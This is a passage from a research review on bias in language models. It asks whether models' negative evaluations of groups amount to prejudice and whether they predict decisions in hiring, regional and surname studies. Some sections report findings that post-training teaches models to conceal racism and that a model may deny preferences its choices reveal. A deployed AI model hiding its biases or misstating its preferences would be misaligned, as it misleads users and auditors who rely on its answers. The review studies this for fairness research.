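The same 23 models then rated how harmful the associations were. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with people's, so they identified much of the harm. In an online summary of the study, Le Jeune and colleagues add that every model wrote associations that it also classified as harmful. The models were less reliable about income, education and employment, where they tended to underestimate the harm. These topics were among those with the most harmful associations.

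A model writes each story separately, and a rich Jewish character in one story is not a stereotype. The pattern exists only across thousands of stories, so a model's ability to judge it as harmful does little to prevent it. Prompts that forbade stereotypes tended to produce somewhat fewer harmful associations than neutral prompts, while prompts that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters did not.

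Many of the harmful associations are also weak evidence about valence. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters creative jobs and to make conservative characters retired. These are stereotypes, but neither shows that the models represent the group in question as bad.

### Concealment, change or different tasks?

Hofmann and colleagues describe human feedback as teaching models to conceal their racism. This concealment could mean that a negative evaluation still affects many of a model's answers and that post-training suppresses it only when a prompt asks about the group openly, which would not require any intention by the model. This explanation fits well with the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and with Deas and McKeown's finding that models call nearly all users warm and competent while their activations distinguish between those users.

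However, nobody has shown that the unfavourable judgements about dialect come from a negative evaluation of Black people. They could come from separate associations between a way of writing and traits such as rudeness or ignorance. In that case there would be no single hidden attitude behind the favourable answers, though the judgements would harm Black users just as much.

Some evidence points to a real change in particular contexts. Törnberg's models favoured Black names when judging hireability, even though the prompts did not mention race. Instruction-tuned Chinese models also tended to write less negatively about "them" in free text, without being asked for an opinion. Neither result looks like a polite answer hiding an unchanged evaluation. But the changes were narrow, since Törnberg's models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

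Differences between the tasks explain much of the rest. The word test forces a model to choose between two groups, while BBQ rewards it for not choosing. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged people one at a time, even though its training hadn't changed. A model could therefore pass one test and fail the other without concealing anything. The Straattaal study also shows that a model can link words with migrants almost perfectly but evaluate them only mildly negatively.

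Task differences should be the default explanation when two measures disagree about the same model. But task differences cannot explain why human feedback greatly improved one measure and left the other almost unchanged, because both tasks stayed the same. Either human feedback suppressed the negative valence, or it really changed the valence but only in certain contexts, and it is hard to tell which from the model's answers alone.

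Researchers could test whether post-training removed a negative evaluation or only suppressed it by training the post-trained model further on text unrelated to social groups. If its old negative answers to direct questions quickly returned, post-training had probably suppressed an evaluation that was still there. If the answers stayed favourable while the model lost other habits from post-training, a lasting change would be more likely. Researchers would need to use the same group names and the same direct and indirect tasks for the base, post-trained and retrained models.

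## Does valence toward a group predict how a model treats its members?

Valence toward a group could predict how a model treats its members in two ways. Within one model, members of groups with lower valence might get less favorable decisions than members of other groups. Between models, the one that represents a group most negatively might also discriminate against it most. Most studies test only one of these relationships, and their results are not evidence for the other.

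### Helping, neglecting and attacking

Even in people, how much someone likes a group is a poor guide to how they will treat it. In *The BIAS Map* (2007), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the Stereotype Content Model from emotions to behaviour, using two surveys of 616 people in total and two experiments with 350. They separated active behaviour, such as helping or harassing a group, from passive behaviour, such as doing business with it or neglecting it. Stereotypes about a group's warmth were associated with active behaviour, and stereotypes about its competence with passive behaviour.

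| Stereotype of the group | Active behaviour | Passive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Help | Association |
| Warm but incompetent | Help | Neglect |
| Cold but competent | Attack | Association |
| Cold and incompetent | Attack | Neglect |

Suppose people rate one group 4 out of 5 for Warmth and 2 for Competence, and rate another group the reverse. Both groups average 3, so they could easily get the same valence score. But people would tend to give the first group charity and pass it over for jobs. They would trade with the second group, but might turn against it in a crisis.

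According to *The Impact of Response Instruction and Target Group on the BIAS Map*, the map's central hypothesis is that stereotypes about a group produce admiration, envy, pity or contempt, and that these emotions produce behaviour toward the group. Nobody has shown that a language model has such emotions, so the map may not apply to models. The map also describes behavioural tendencies that people reported, which may differ from how they act.

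### Word embeddings and the applications built on them

Computer scientists have debated a similar question since before chatbots. Intrinsic measures, such as the WEAT, assess bias in a model's vectors, while extrinsic measures assess bias in the errors of an application that uses those vectors. For years, many researchers assumed that reducing intrinsic bias would also reduce extrinsic bias.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on hundreds of models. They made word embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the trained vectors. After each change, they measured the WEAT score and trained an application on the new vectors. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming",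 and the others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

No correlation appeared in every condition. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec embeddings and none with fastText embeddings. For hate speech, most conditions showed no correlation and some showed a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to test applications directly.

This result provides little evidence about valence, because the English tests measured associations of men and women with careers, science and the arts. Only the Spanish test for migrants used pleasant and unpleasant words, and it was rough because it represented migrants by first names that Spanish speakers consider lower-class and that are rare in tweets. The only positive correlation for migrants appeared in one small subset of the data, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought it was probably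 noise.

Later studies suggest that intrinsic and extrinsic measures agree when they cover the same material. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an experiment that had found a strong correlation when both measures used the same dataset. When the researchers took the intrinsic measure on a different dataset, the correlation vanished (r² = 0.025). *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' analysis with WEAT lists drawn from the application tests themselves. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even with a WEAT score of zero, the pronoun program was noticeably less accurate on sentences that went against gender stereotypes.

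The choice of intrinsic measure matters too. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a variant of the WEAT correlated strongly with bias in a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, while another popular measure correlated less strongly. But the comparison used only five language models, so a strong correlation could arise by chance.

All these applications needed further training on top of the vectors, and that training could add or remove bias. People now mostly use language models without training them for each task, so the old results are weak evidence either way about current models.

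### From valence to image search

The strongest correlations come from models that handle both pictures and text. Models such as CLIP place pictures and words in one vector space, so a program can find the words that best fit a picture without further training. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and White men. They scored each image's valence by its similarity to 25 positive and 25 negative words. Then they had the model retrieve the 500 best-fitting words from a list of about 20,000 and averaged human ratings of how pleasant those words are.

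Across three models, the two scores had an average correlation of 0.81 from pictures to the names of groups and 0.78 from names to pictures. Ghate and colleagues' headline figure of 0.83, from 114 analyses, also includes checks that don't concern bias, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words.

As with SBERT, these correlations are high partly because both scores come from the same vectors. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link isn't automatic, since its strength varied by group. When one model retrieved pictures, the correlation was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. So the link can weaken, but the two measures still overlap far more than a valence score and a hiring decision would.

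Ghate and colleagues also calculated each correlation within a single group. A high correlation for Black women therefore means that images of Black women with lower valence scores tend to retrieve harsher words than other images of Black women. It doesn't measure whether Black women get harsher words than White women. They probably do, since Black women had the lowest average valence of the six groups (−1.43 in standardised units, compared with 0.45 for White women).

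### What a model infers about its user

A model can also treat people differently because it has inferred which group they belong to. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on four open models using 2,500 invented conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class. The probes also worked when users gave only a name or a job. In Qwen3 14B, for instance, an occupation's "female" score correlated at 0.87 with the share of US workers in that job who are women.

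They then tested career advice by having models choose between a job stereotyped as male and one stereotyped as female. The model's stored notes about the user mentioned only a favourite sport. GPT-5 recommended the male-stereotyped job in 82.7 per cent of cases when the sport was associated with men and, according to the paper's text, in 62.5 per cent when it was associated with women. The chart's caption suggests that 62.5 per cent is instead the share of female-stereotyped jobs, which would make the gap 45 points rather than 20. When users asked what career they could pursue "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 asked for more context over 98 per cent of the time.

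The study doesn't fully connect the representations with the advice. Steering along the race direction changed a model's guess about where the user's parents came from, and steering along the gender direction changed its guess about the user's first name. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't describe testing whether steering changes the career advice, and they couldn't examine GPT-5's activations because OpenAI doesn't release them.

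More importantly, neither the probes nor the advice measured whether a model represents women as good or bad. A model that recommends nursing to a woman because of a stereotype about jobs may still evaluate women very favourably. A model can therefore treat two groups differently even if its valence toward both is the same. Deas and McKeown's probes for warm and cold users, which predicted the quality of the replies, came closer to measuring valence, but toward individuals rather than groups.

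### Thirty-four regions of China

The best data for comparing groups within one model come from *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*. Six models from 2026 rated people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight favourable traits, four for Warmth and four for Competence. The models then made nine kinds of decision between two people who differed only in region, such as which one to trust with an important matter. Each model made 10,098 choices, covering every pair of regions in both orders for each kind of decision. A region's decision score is the share of its comparisons in which the model chose the person from that region.

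The negative correlations between Warmth and Competence ranged from −0.56 in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to −0.16 in GPT-5.4, and all except GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. These correlations make the regions a good test of whether decisions follow overall liking or one particular trait.

The paper doesn't report how well the ratings predict the choices, but every score is published. For GPT-5.4, the scores give these correlations across the 34 regions.

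| How often GPT-5.4 chose people from a region as | Average of all eight traits | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to have a high-prestige job | 0.58 | 0.83 | −0.36 |
| A long-term romantic partner | 0.61 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| The person to trust with an important matter | 0.48 | 0.62 | −0.22 |

The average of the eight traits is a reasonable stand-in for general valence, and it predicts the choices. But Competence alone predicts the choices better, even for romantic partners. The negative correlations for Warmth mostly reflect its trade-off with Competence. When Competence is held constant, the Warmth correlations are all within about 0.12 of zero.

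GPT-5.4 gave Beijing and Inner Mongolia the same mean rating across the eight traits (3.79), but it rated people from Inner Mongolia as more trustworthy (4.1, compared with 3.0). Yet it chose the person from Beijing as the more trustworthy one in 97 per cent of comparisons and the person from Inner Mongolia in 15 per cent. Across all the regions, ratings of trustworthiness were almost unrelated to these choices (r = −0.12).

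Part of the explanation may be that "trustworthy" has two meanings. The models rated their impression of people's character, but the choice was about who should handle an important matter, which also takes ability. Wealth probably also matters. Averaged over the six models, a region's economic output correlated at 0.81 with its Competence ratings, and its income per person correlated at 0.72 with its success in the choices about romance, cooperation and trust.

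The results also fit the BIAS map better than they first seem to. The map links Competence to association, which includes choosing someone as a partner or colleague. It links Warmth to helping and harming, which none of the nine tasks tested.

Some of the choices are closer to guesses about people than to treatment of them. The questions about work asked which of two people was more likely to have a particular job, such as lawyer or delivery courier. If more lawyers come from Beijing, it is sensible to guess that the person from Beijing is the lawyer. The models also had to choose every time, so the scores measure how consistent a preference is more than how strong it is, as in Bai and colleagues' word test.

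A developer comparing these models, however, could not have relied on mild stereotypes as a sign of even choices. Claude Sonnet 5 varied its trait ratings least between regions (an average standard deviation of 0.43), but it was one of the two models whose choices depended most on region. GLM-5.2 had the largest differences in ratings (0.66) and the smallest in choices.

### Surnames in Chile

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the link directly across models. Some Chilean surnames are typical of the country's elite. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, divided 100 points of probability among more and less prestigious universities or types of school for people with various surnames. In a separate task, they scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant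 appeared with an elite surname, a common surname and no name, with the same evidence each time.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on applicants' scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.00 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.05 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.02 |
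| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.03 |

Abdullah X concluded that the effect on decisions was within 0.1 standard deviations of zero in five of the models, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference. The rarity of elite surnames doesn't explain the associations, since all eight models gave these surnames more high-status points than equally rare surnames with no known status.

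The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across the eight models. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8 because the sample is so small, so the result is compatible with a strong link or with none. The correlation across 80 combinations of model and surname pair was 0.07, which is better evidence that any link was weak under these conditions.

A general reluctance to judge people by surname can't explain the result for Gemini. Even when the models could answer that a surname was not enough information, Gemini inferred high status for every elite surname. Yet it followed the evidence almost perfectly when scoring applicants, with a rank correlation of 0.996 between its scores and the correct ones. Most of the applications came with an explicit scoring scheme, which left little room for a surname to matter. Removing the scheme didn't produce a reliable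 advantage for elite names either, though real applications are messier than these.

The associations also concerned status rather than valence. A model can link a surname with expensive schools without representing the family as good, and a legal-aid office might even prefer applicants who seem poor.

### Hiring experiments

Studies of hiring give more varied results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five older models, including GPT-4o mini, then estimated a salary and wrote a short recommendation.

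Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. The recommendations for women contained more words about Warmth and fewer about assertiveness. This looks like the pattern Fiske and colleagues describe in people's ratings of women.

However, the résumés described men and women differently. A male version might say "technical lead" where the female version said "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues swapped these descriptions between the sexes. The descriptions written for men raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. The differences in Warmth mostly came from the descriptions too. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a modest pay gap than of models showing positive valence toward women but giving them lower salaries.

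Other experiments have found advantages for groups that association tests link with negative words. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic details about a job led to interview rates up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The models Törnberg tested also rated people with typically Black names as more hireable. But in Bai and colleagues' word test, models strongly paired "black" with unpleasant words. These studies used different models and ways of indicating race, so they don't prove that any one model both associates a group with unpleasant words and favours it. Even so, they show that an auditor can't safely infer the direction of a hiring bias from a word test.

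Models do not favour Black candidates in every hiring experiment. Keita and colleagues also cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. A measure of valence toward Black people in general would not show this difference between men and women.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports larger racial gaps, measured with impact ratios. An impact ratio divides a group's rate of favourable scores by the best-scoring group's rate, so 1 means equal rates.

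| Model | Lowest impact ratio for race |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.67 |
| Match Score, a specialised hiring tool | 0.96 |

The researchers attribute the low impact ratios to bias in the language models, but the ratios could also be low because applicants in different groups have different qualifications. Comparing versions of one résumé that differ only in the name would rule this out. The ratios show which groups would lose out if an employer used these scores, but not whether valence affected the scores.

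A model's associations with a group and its decisions about group members sometimes show the same bias. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found bias against dialect speakers in both an association task and a decision task. In the association task, 117 of 120 combinations of model, trait and way of indicating dialect showed significant bias. Because nearly all of them did, the results can reveal little about whether stronger associations lead to worse decisions. Bai and colleagues did find such a link across individual answers, but their decision task closely resembled their word test.

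### Why the link may look weaker than it is

Some of the weak correlations may come from poor measurement. If the reliability of a measure is the correlation between its results on two occasions, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the association measure × reliability of the decision measure)

If the true correlation is 0.6 but the two measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the expected observed correlation is only 0.23. With eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would nearly always miss the link. The 34 regions are a larger sample, but the correlation of 0.48 for trust still has a confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.70.

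Association also can't predict differences in treatment if models all treat a group alike. In the Chilean study, almost no model favoured elite names, so even a perfect measure of association could not have predicted which models favoured them more. Post-training could cause this uniformity if, as Törnberg suggests, developers focus on certain kinds of bias. It could even reverse the link between association and treatment in well-known cases, such as Black names on résumés. Regional origin in China may have received less attention, which would explain why similar models, including Claude Sonnet 5 in both studies, treated surnames equally but regions very unequally. But the difference in tasks is at least as good an explanation, because the regional study forced a choice between otherwise identical people, while the Chilean study asked for a score based on evidence.

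Better measures of general valence would not help if a decision depends on one trait. GPT-5.4's choices between regions followed Competence closely, and an overall score dilutes Competence with Warmth. A direct test would compare the same groups across jobs that call for different traits, such as hospice carer and tax accountant. If general valence drives the decisions, the same groups should do well in both jobs. If the relevant stereotype drives them, groups that the model rates as warm but less competent should do better as carers than as accountants.

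## Should a model's evaluation of a group be called prejudice?

Calling someone prejudiced implies that they will also judge or treat a group badly in new situations. A model's valence score should be called prejudice only if it supports a similar prediction. Models' associations with a group don't consistently predict their decisions about it, which gives some reason to doubt that the score does.

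Nicolas and Caliskan use the word "prejudice" for general valence. In effect, they assume that prejudice toward a group is an overall evaluation of it, and that general valence measures how a model evaluates the group overall. Critics can reject the first assumption by arguing that prejudice also requires feeling or endorsement. They can reject the second by arguing that the model's answers merely reflect what society thinks, or that they change too much between prompts to count as one attitude.

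### Feeling and endorsement

Prejudiced people usually feel something, such as disgust or fear, and many stand by their view when challenged. A score from 1 to 5 doesn't show that a model does either of these things. Finding a direction for pleasantness inside a model doesn't show that the model feels anything, because a program can represent a word as unpleasant without experiencing anything.

Endorsement is easier to test, since a model can state a view and defend it, but requiring it for prejudice is too strict even for people. Many of us would call an employer prejudiced if they sincerely believed in equality but kept turning down good Black applicants. *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, the page for a Hear This Idea interview with a philosopher, likewise points out that people can hold patronising or malicious attitudes even when nothing is wrong with their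 explicit factual beliefs.

A functional account drops both requirements and identifies a bias by what it does. In *The Structure of Bias*, Johnson argues that a bias can be a pattern in how someone moves from one belief to another, for example from "this applicant is a student" to "this applicant will be noisy", even if their mind represents no stereotype or attitude. In *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson argues that both human and machine bias can emerge from seemingly innocuous ways of processing information.

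If the functional account is extended to prejudice, a model is prejudiced only if it has a stable disposition to evaluate a group's members as worse and that disposition guides its behaviour. This extension is disputable because Johnson writes about bias, which is broader than prejudice, and defines it by its effects on mental states, which language models may not have. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes that language models have robust internal representations but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act.

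Researchers can test for such dispositions, but no accepted test would show that a model feels dislike. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over models' human-like capacities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Another bias experiment is unlikely to resolve these disagreements.

### Reporting an attitude and having one

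A model's low rating of a group may be only a correct report of public opinion, just as someone who says that most people dislike estate agents may still be fond of them.

Nicolas and Caliskan found that models' "cultural" and "personal" stereotypes overlap, but a model could answer the personal question by repeating what people commonly say, so the overlap doesn't show whether the evaluations are the model's own. A better test would have a model make decisions about members of groups it describes as unpopular, using prompts that don't mention society. If the model treated them worse than comparable people from popular groups, its low ratings would seem to be more than reports of public opinion.

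Another way around the problem is to ask the model what it would prefer.

### Whose lives would a model rather save?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which state of the world they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question and presented the options in both orders. They then used Thurstone's method, which also produced the Warmth and Competence rankings in *SCoUT*, to place each outcome on a single scale. They call an outcome's position on this scale its utility.

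The larger models' preferences were consistent. For the largest, the chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1 per cent. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models.

To compare groups, Mazeika and colleagues varied how many people an outcome would save and where they came from. For each group, they fitted the curve

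U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. They then calculated how many lives from one group had the same utility as one life from another. GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked outright.

These exchange rates can make a preference look stronger than it is. If two groups' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

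rate = exp(difference in b / a)

Suppose the difference in b is 0.46 and each judgement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If both options save the same number of people, the model will pick the favoured group 63 per cent of the time. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is 1.6 to one. With a slope of 0.2, it is ten to one, although the preference between equal numbers hasn't changed. So a rate of ten to one may come from a mild preference in a model whose choices depend only weakly on how many people are saved.

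The question also leaves open whether the people in the other option will die, so a model could treat both options as good news.

### When the model can decline to choose

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the unequal values came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. They conclude that such answers largely result from the format of the question.

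Other models also choose a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and included "equal preference" and "depends" among the possible answers. The models chose one of these two in 48.2 to 100 per cent of their answers, depending on the model.

As with valence ratings, neutral answers may reflect caution rather than indifference. Forcing an indifferent model to choose doesn't explain a consistent ranking of countries. Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no clear preference often pick the same letter whatever it stands for, which averages out to 50–50 when the options are swapped. Perhaps GPT-4o leans slightly toward some countries, but the lean affects its answers only when it can't say that all lives count equally. Whether that resembles prejudice depends on whether the lean shows up anywhere else.

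### Do the preferences survive a change of task?

Mazeika and colleagues tested their method by translating and rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options, and placing the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed much the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, make the same choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task at all.

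The models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which country has "cooler people". The researchers tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's choices differed between each pair of tasks, and found significant differences in 37 per cent of these tests, compared with 10 per cent when they only paraphrased the prompt and 5 per cent when they varied the temperature. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script, and countries of the Global North more when they had no task. A question asked without a task is therefore not a neutral baseline, although most valence ratings come from such questions.

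Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings for different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, which seems to support Mazeika and colleagues, but many of the comparisons were easy, such as nuclear war against a gift of money. For the outcomes about human lives in seven world regions, the average correlation was 0.88, and Qwen3's two least similar tasks had a correlation of 0.42. The overall correlation can therefore be high even when a model's ranking of groups of people changes a lot between tasks. The same problem affects Mazeika and colleagues' checks, which also correlated utilities across different kinds of outcome.

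This evidence weakens the claim that a model has one fixed attitude toward each group, but it doesn't show that the answers are random. A correlation of 0.88 is still high, and the shift toward the Global South in video scripts was systematic. People also talk about groups differently in a newspaper than among friends. However, Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the task changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted. If only the guess changed, the model may be reporting views it expects from a Reddit user rather than expressing its own.

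### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that models use their utilities to make decisions, but a model that names a painting is still only answering a question about preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well a model works. They measured seven models' preferences about policies and about saving the lives of animals and of people from different countries and religions. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices they had not been fitted to. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In one version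 of the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund an outcome the model had ranked high if its text won; in the other, the promised outcome was one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the texts without seeing the promises.

| Versions compared | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong encouragement vs none | 76.8% |
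| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause vs no cause | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for the first row is 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any effect of the models' preferences was small. The other rows show that the judges could detect differences in quality and that a bad enough consequence made the models write worse.

However, most of the pairs offered two good outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Someone with a strong bias toward one country might still write equally well for either cause. Prejudice also tends to appear more in how people treat a group's members than in how hard they work toward an outcome. Zhou and Ackerman therefore give good evidence that these preferences don't motivate models, but weaker evidence about discrimination. GPT-5.4's choices between people from Chinese regions did follow its trait ratings, though mainly its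 ratings of Competence.

### Bias without a prejudiced agent

Some psychologists think that even in people, implicit bias is better understood as a property of places than of individuals. *The Bias of Crowds* (2017) starts from the puzzle that implicit biases are widespread and robust on average, yet each person's bias is unstable over a few weeks. In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) attribute this pattern to how easily a concept comes to mind, which depends on both the person and their surroundings. Averaging over many people removes most of the individual fluctuation and leaves the influence of the place.

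In one example, students at 18 universities took an implicit bias test twice. Individuals' two scores correlated at only 0.25, while the universities' averages correlated at 0.72. Average bias today is also higher in American counties that relied more on slavery in 1860.

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that implicit bias is still a property of individuals, and that averages are more stable only because they contain less measurement error. They warn against reading too much into this stability, since average bias by day of the week is also extremely stable (r = 0.95), even though the day explains only about 0.01 per cent of the variation between scores. Payne and colleagues accept the statistics but argue that differences between places can still be real and important.

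Apsel and Jones apply the environmental view to language models, whose associations come from regularities in text. A library can contain a strong bias against a group without being prejudiced itself, and a model could carry bias in the same way. Resnik (2024) goes further in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, arguing that harmful biases are an inevitable consequence of how these models are designed. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause, which also fits the environmental view.

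The comparison with a library is limited because developers choose the training text and the post-training. Models that learned from similar text can still evaluate a group differently. In Abramski and colleagues' word networks, Mistral and Llama 3 evaluated Muslims more positively than Christians, but Haiku did not. Part of a model's valence therefore comes from its developer's decisions, and tracing the rest to society doesn't relieve the developer of responsibility for it.

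A widely used model is also part of its users' surroundings. Payne and colleagues imagine students whose implicit bias rises because they walk past a Confederate monument on the way to class. If surroundings do affect people this way, a chatbot that repeats a bias to millions of users could have a similar effect, whether or not it has any attitude of its own.

The weekday result is a caution for research on models. With enough prompts, researchers can reliably measure even a trivial difference between two groups, so a stable score does not necessarily mean the difference is important.

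### Four hard cases

The accounts disagree most clearly about cases in which a score and an attitude seem to come apart.

| Case | Any overall evaluation counts | Feeling or endorsement required | Stable disposition that guides behaviour | Property of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating of "criminals" | Prejudice | Not shown | Only if it affects treatment | Reflects a common view |
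| Correct report that a group is disliked | Prejudice, if the rating is taken at face value | No | No, unless the dislike carries over into treatment | Society's bias, recorded by the model |
| Warm but patronising descriptions of women | Favourable prejudice | Not shown | Yes, if women get worse treatment as a result | Bias in how people write about women |
| Hostility in only one language | Prejudice in that language | Not shown | Yes, within that language | Bias in that language's text |

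If any negative evaluation is prejudice, a low rating of criminals counts as much as a low rating of Catholics. The functional account doesn't fully solve this problem, because trusting convicted fraudsters less with money is a stable disposition but also sensible. It lacks a standard for when an evaluation is justified. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as systematic deviation from genuine norms, and Johnson compares this account with the functional one in a commentary listed on PhilPeople. By Kelly's standard, it might be fair to rate criminals low on honesty but unfair to reject a gardener over a 20-year-old shoplifting conviction. People will often disagree about the norms.

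Suppose Americans rate a group 2.1 on average, and a model asked about American opinion answers 2. The model is right, and one trained to answer 4 would mislead anyone studying discrimination. But if the model also scored the group's loan applications lower than identical ones from other people, the accuracy of its report would not justify those scores.

High valence can hide condescension. GPT-3.5 used a larger share of Warmth words for women than for men (a difference of 1.40 standard deviations), with no significant difference in direction. That difference alone isn't patronising, but it would be if the model praised women's kindness and steered them away from engineering. Researchers using the functional account can detect this only if they look at specific kinds of treatment, because a favourable overall score doesn't make up for denying a woman good career advice.

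A model might describe a minority warmly in English but with contempt in the main language of the country where most of its members live. If prejudice required the same attitude in every language, this model would not count as prejudiced. That can't be right, because many of the people affected would meet the contempt every time they used the model. A disposition can be stable and still depend on the setting. For example, a man who insults immigrants only among his friends is prejudiced, even if he is polite at work. The environmental view explains the model's behavior most easily, since text in different languages comes from different communities.

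### What would justify the stronger word?

On the functional account, the word "prejudice" would be justified if a model evaluated a group negatively in its own judgements as well as in its reports about society, and treated the group's members worse when their membership was irrelevant. The negative evaluation would have to remain after controlling for definitions, ambiguous names and accounts of mistreatment, and hold across wordings and tasks, at least within one language or setting. The most convincing evidence would come from changing the evaluation inside the model and finding that its treatment of the group's members changed too.

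No published study appears to have shown all this for one model and one group. "Negative valence" is therefore the safer description for now, and "prejudice-like" is reasonable where a model has both evaluated a group negatively and treated it worse. Even complete evidence would not show that a model feels anything, so anyone who thinks prejudice requires feeling would still reject the word.

An auditor can test a model for unfairness without using the word "prejudice". An employer needs to know whether a hiring model gives some applicants unfairly low scores, and those applicants lose the job whether the cause is a general evaluation of their group, a stereotype about its abilities or a quirk in how the model handles their names. The word can also mislead by suggesting that a single attitude causes many results, so a developer might assume that fixing the results of one test had fixed the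 others. But if researchers found a stable evaluation that affected many kinds of decision, "prejudice" would be a useful warning to expect harm in untested tasks.

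## What should a fairness audit measure?

Most current audits score the tone of a model's writing, run the model on a stereotype benchmark, or compare how often it selects people from different groups. The first two measure representation (how the model portrays a group), and the third measures outcomes (what happens to the group's members). A model's associations with a group don't reliably predict its decisions, so auditors can't infer good outcomes from good results on representation.

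To score tone, an auditor has the model complete many sentences about each group and runs the results through a classifier. Sentiment classifiers rate how positive a text is, and toxicity classifiers rate how rude or hateful it is. This takes little work, but it can miss stereotypes. A model could write that women look after everyone and men run the company, and get equally good scores for both. The classifier may also be biased, so an auditor should check whether it gives "I am a gay man" a worse score than "I am a tall man" before attributing bad scores to the model.

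A stereotype benchmark is a fixed set of questions or sentences about known stereotypes. It can catch the difference between carers and managers that a tone score misses, but only if its designers included that difference.

### What the law requires in late 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using software to screen people for jobs or promotions unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares how many people in each group score above the median. The audit rules set no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

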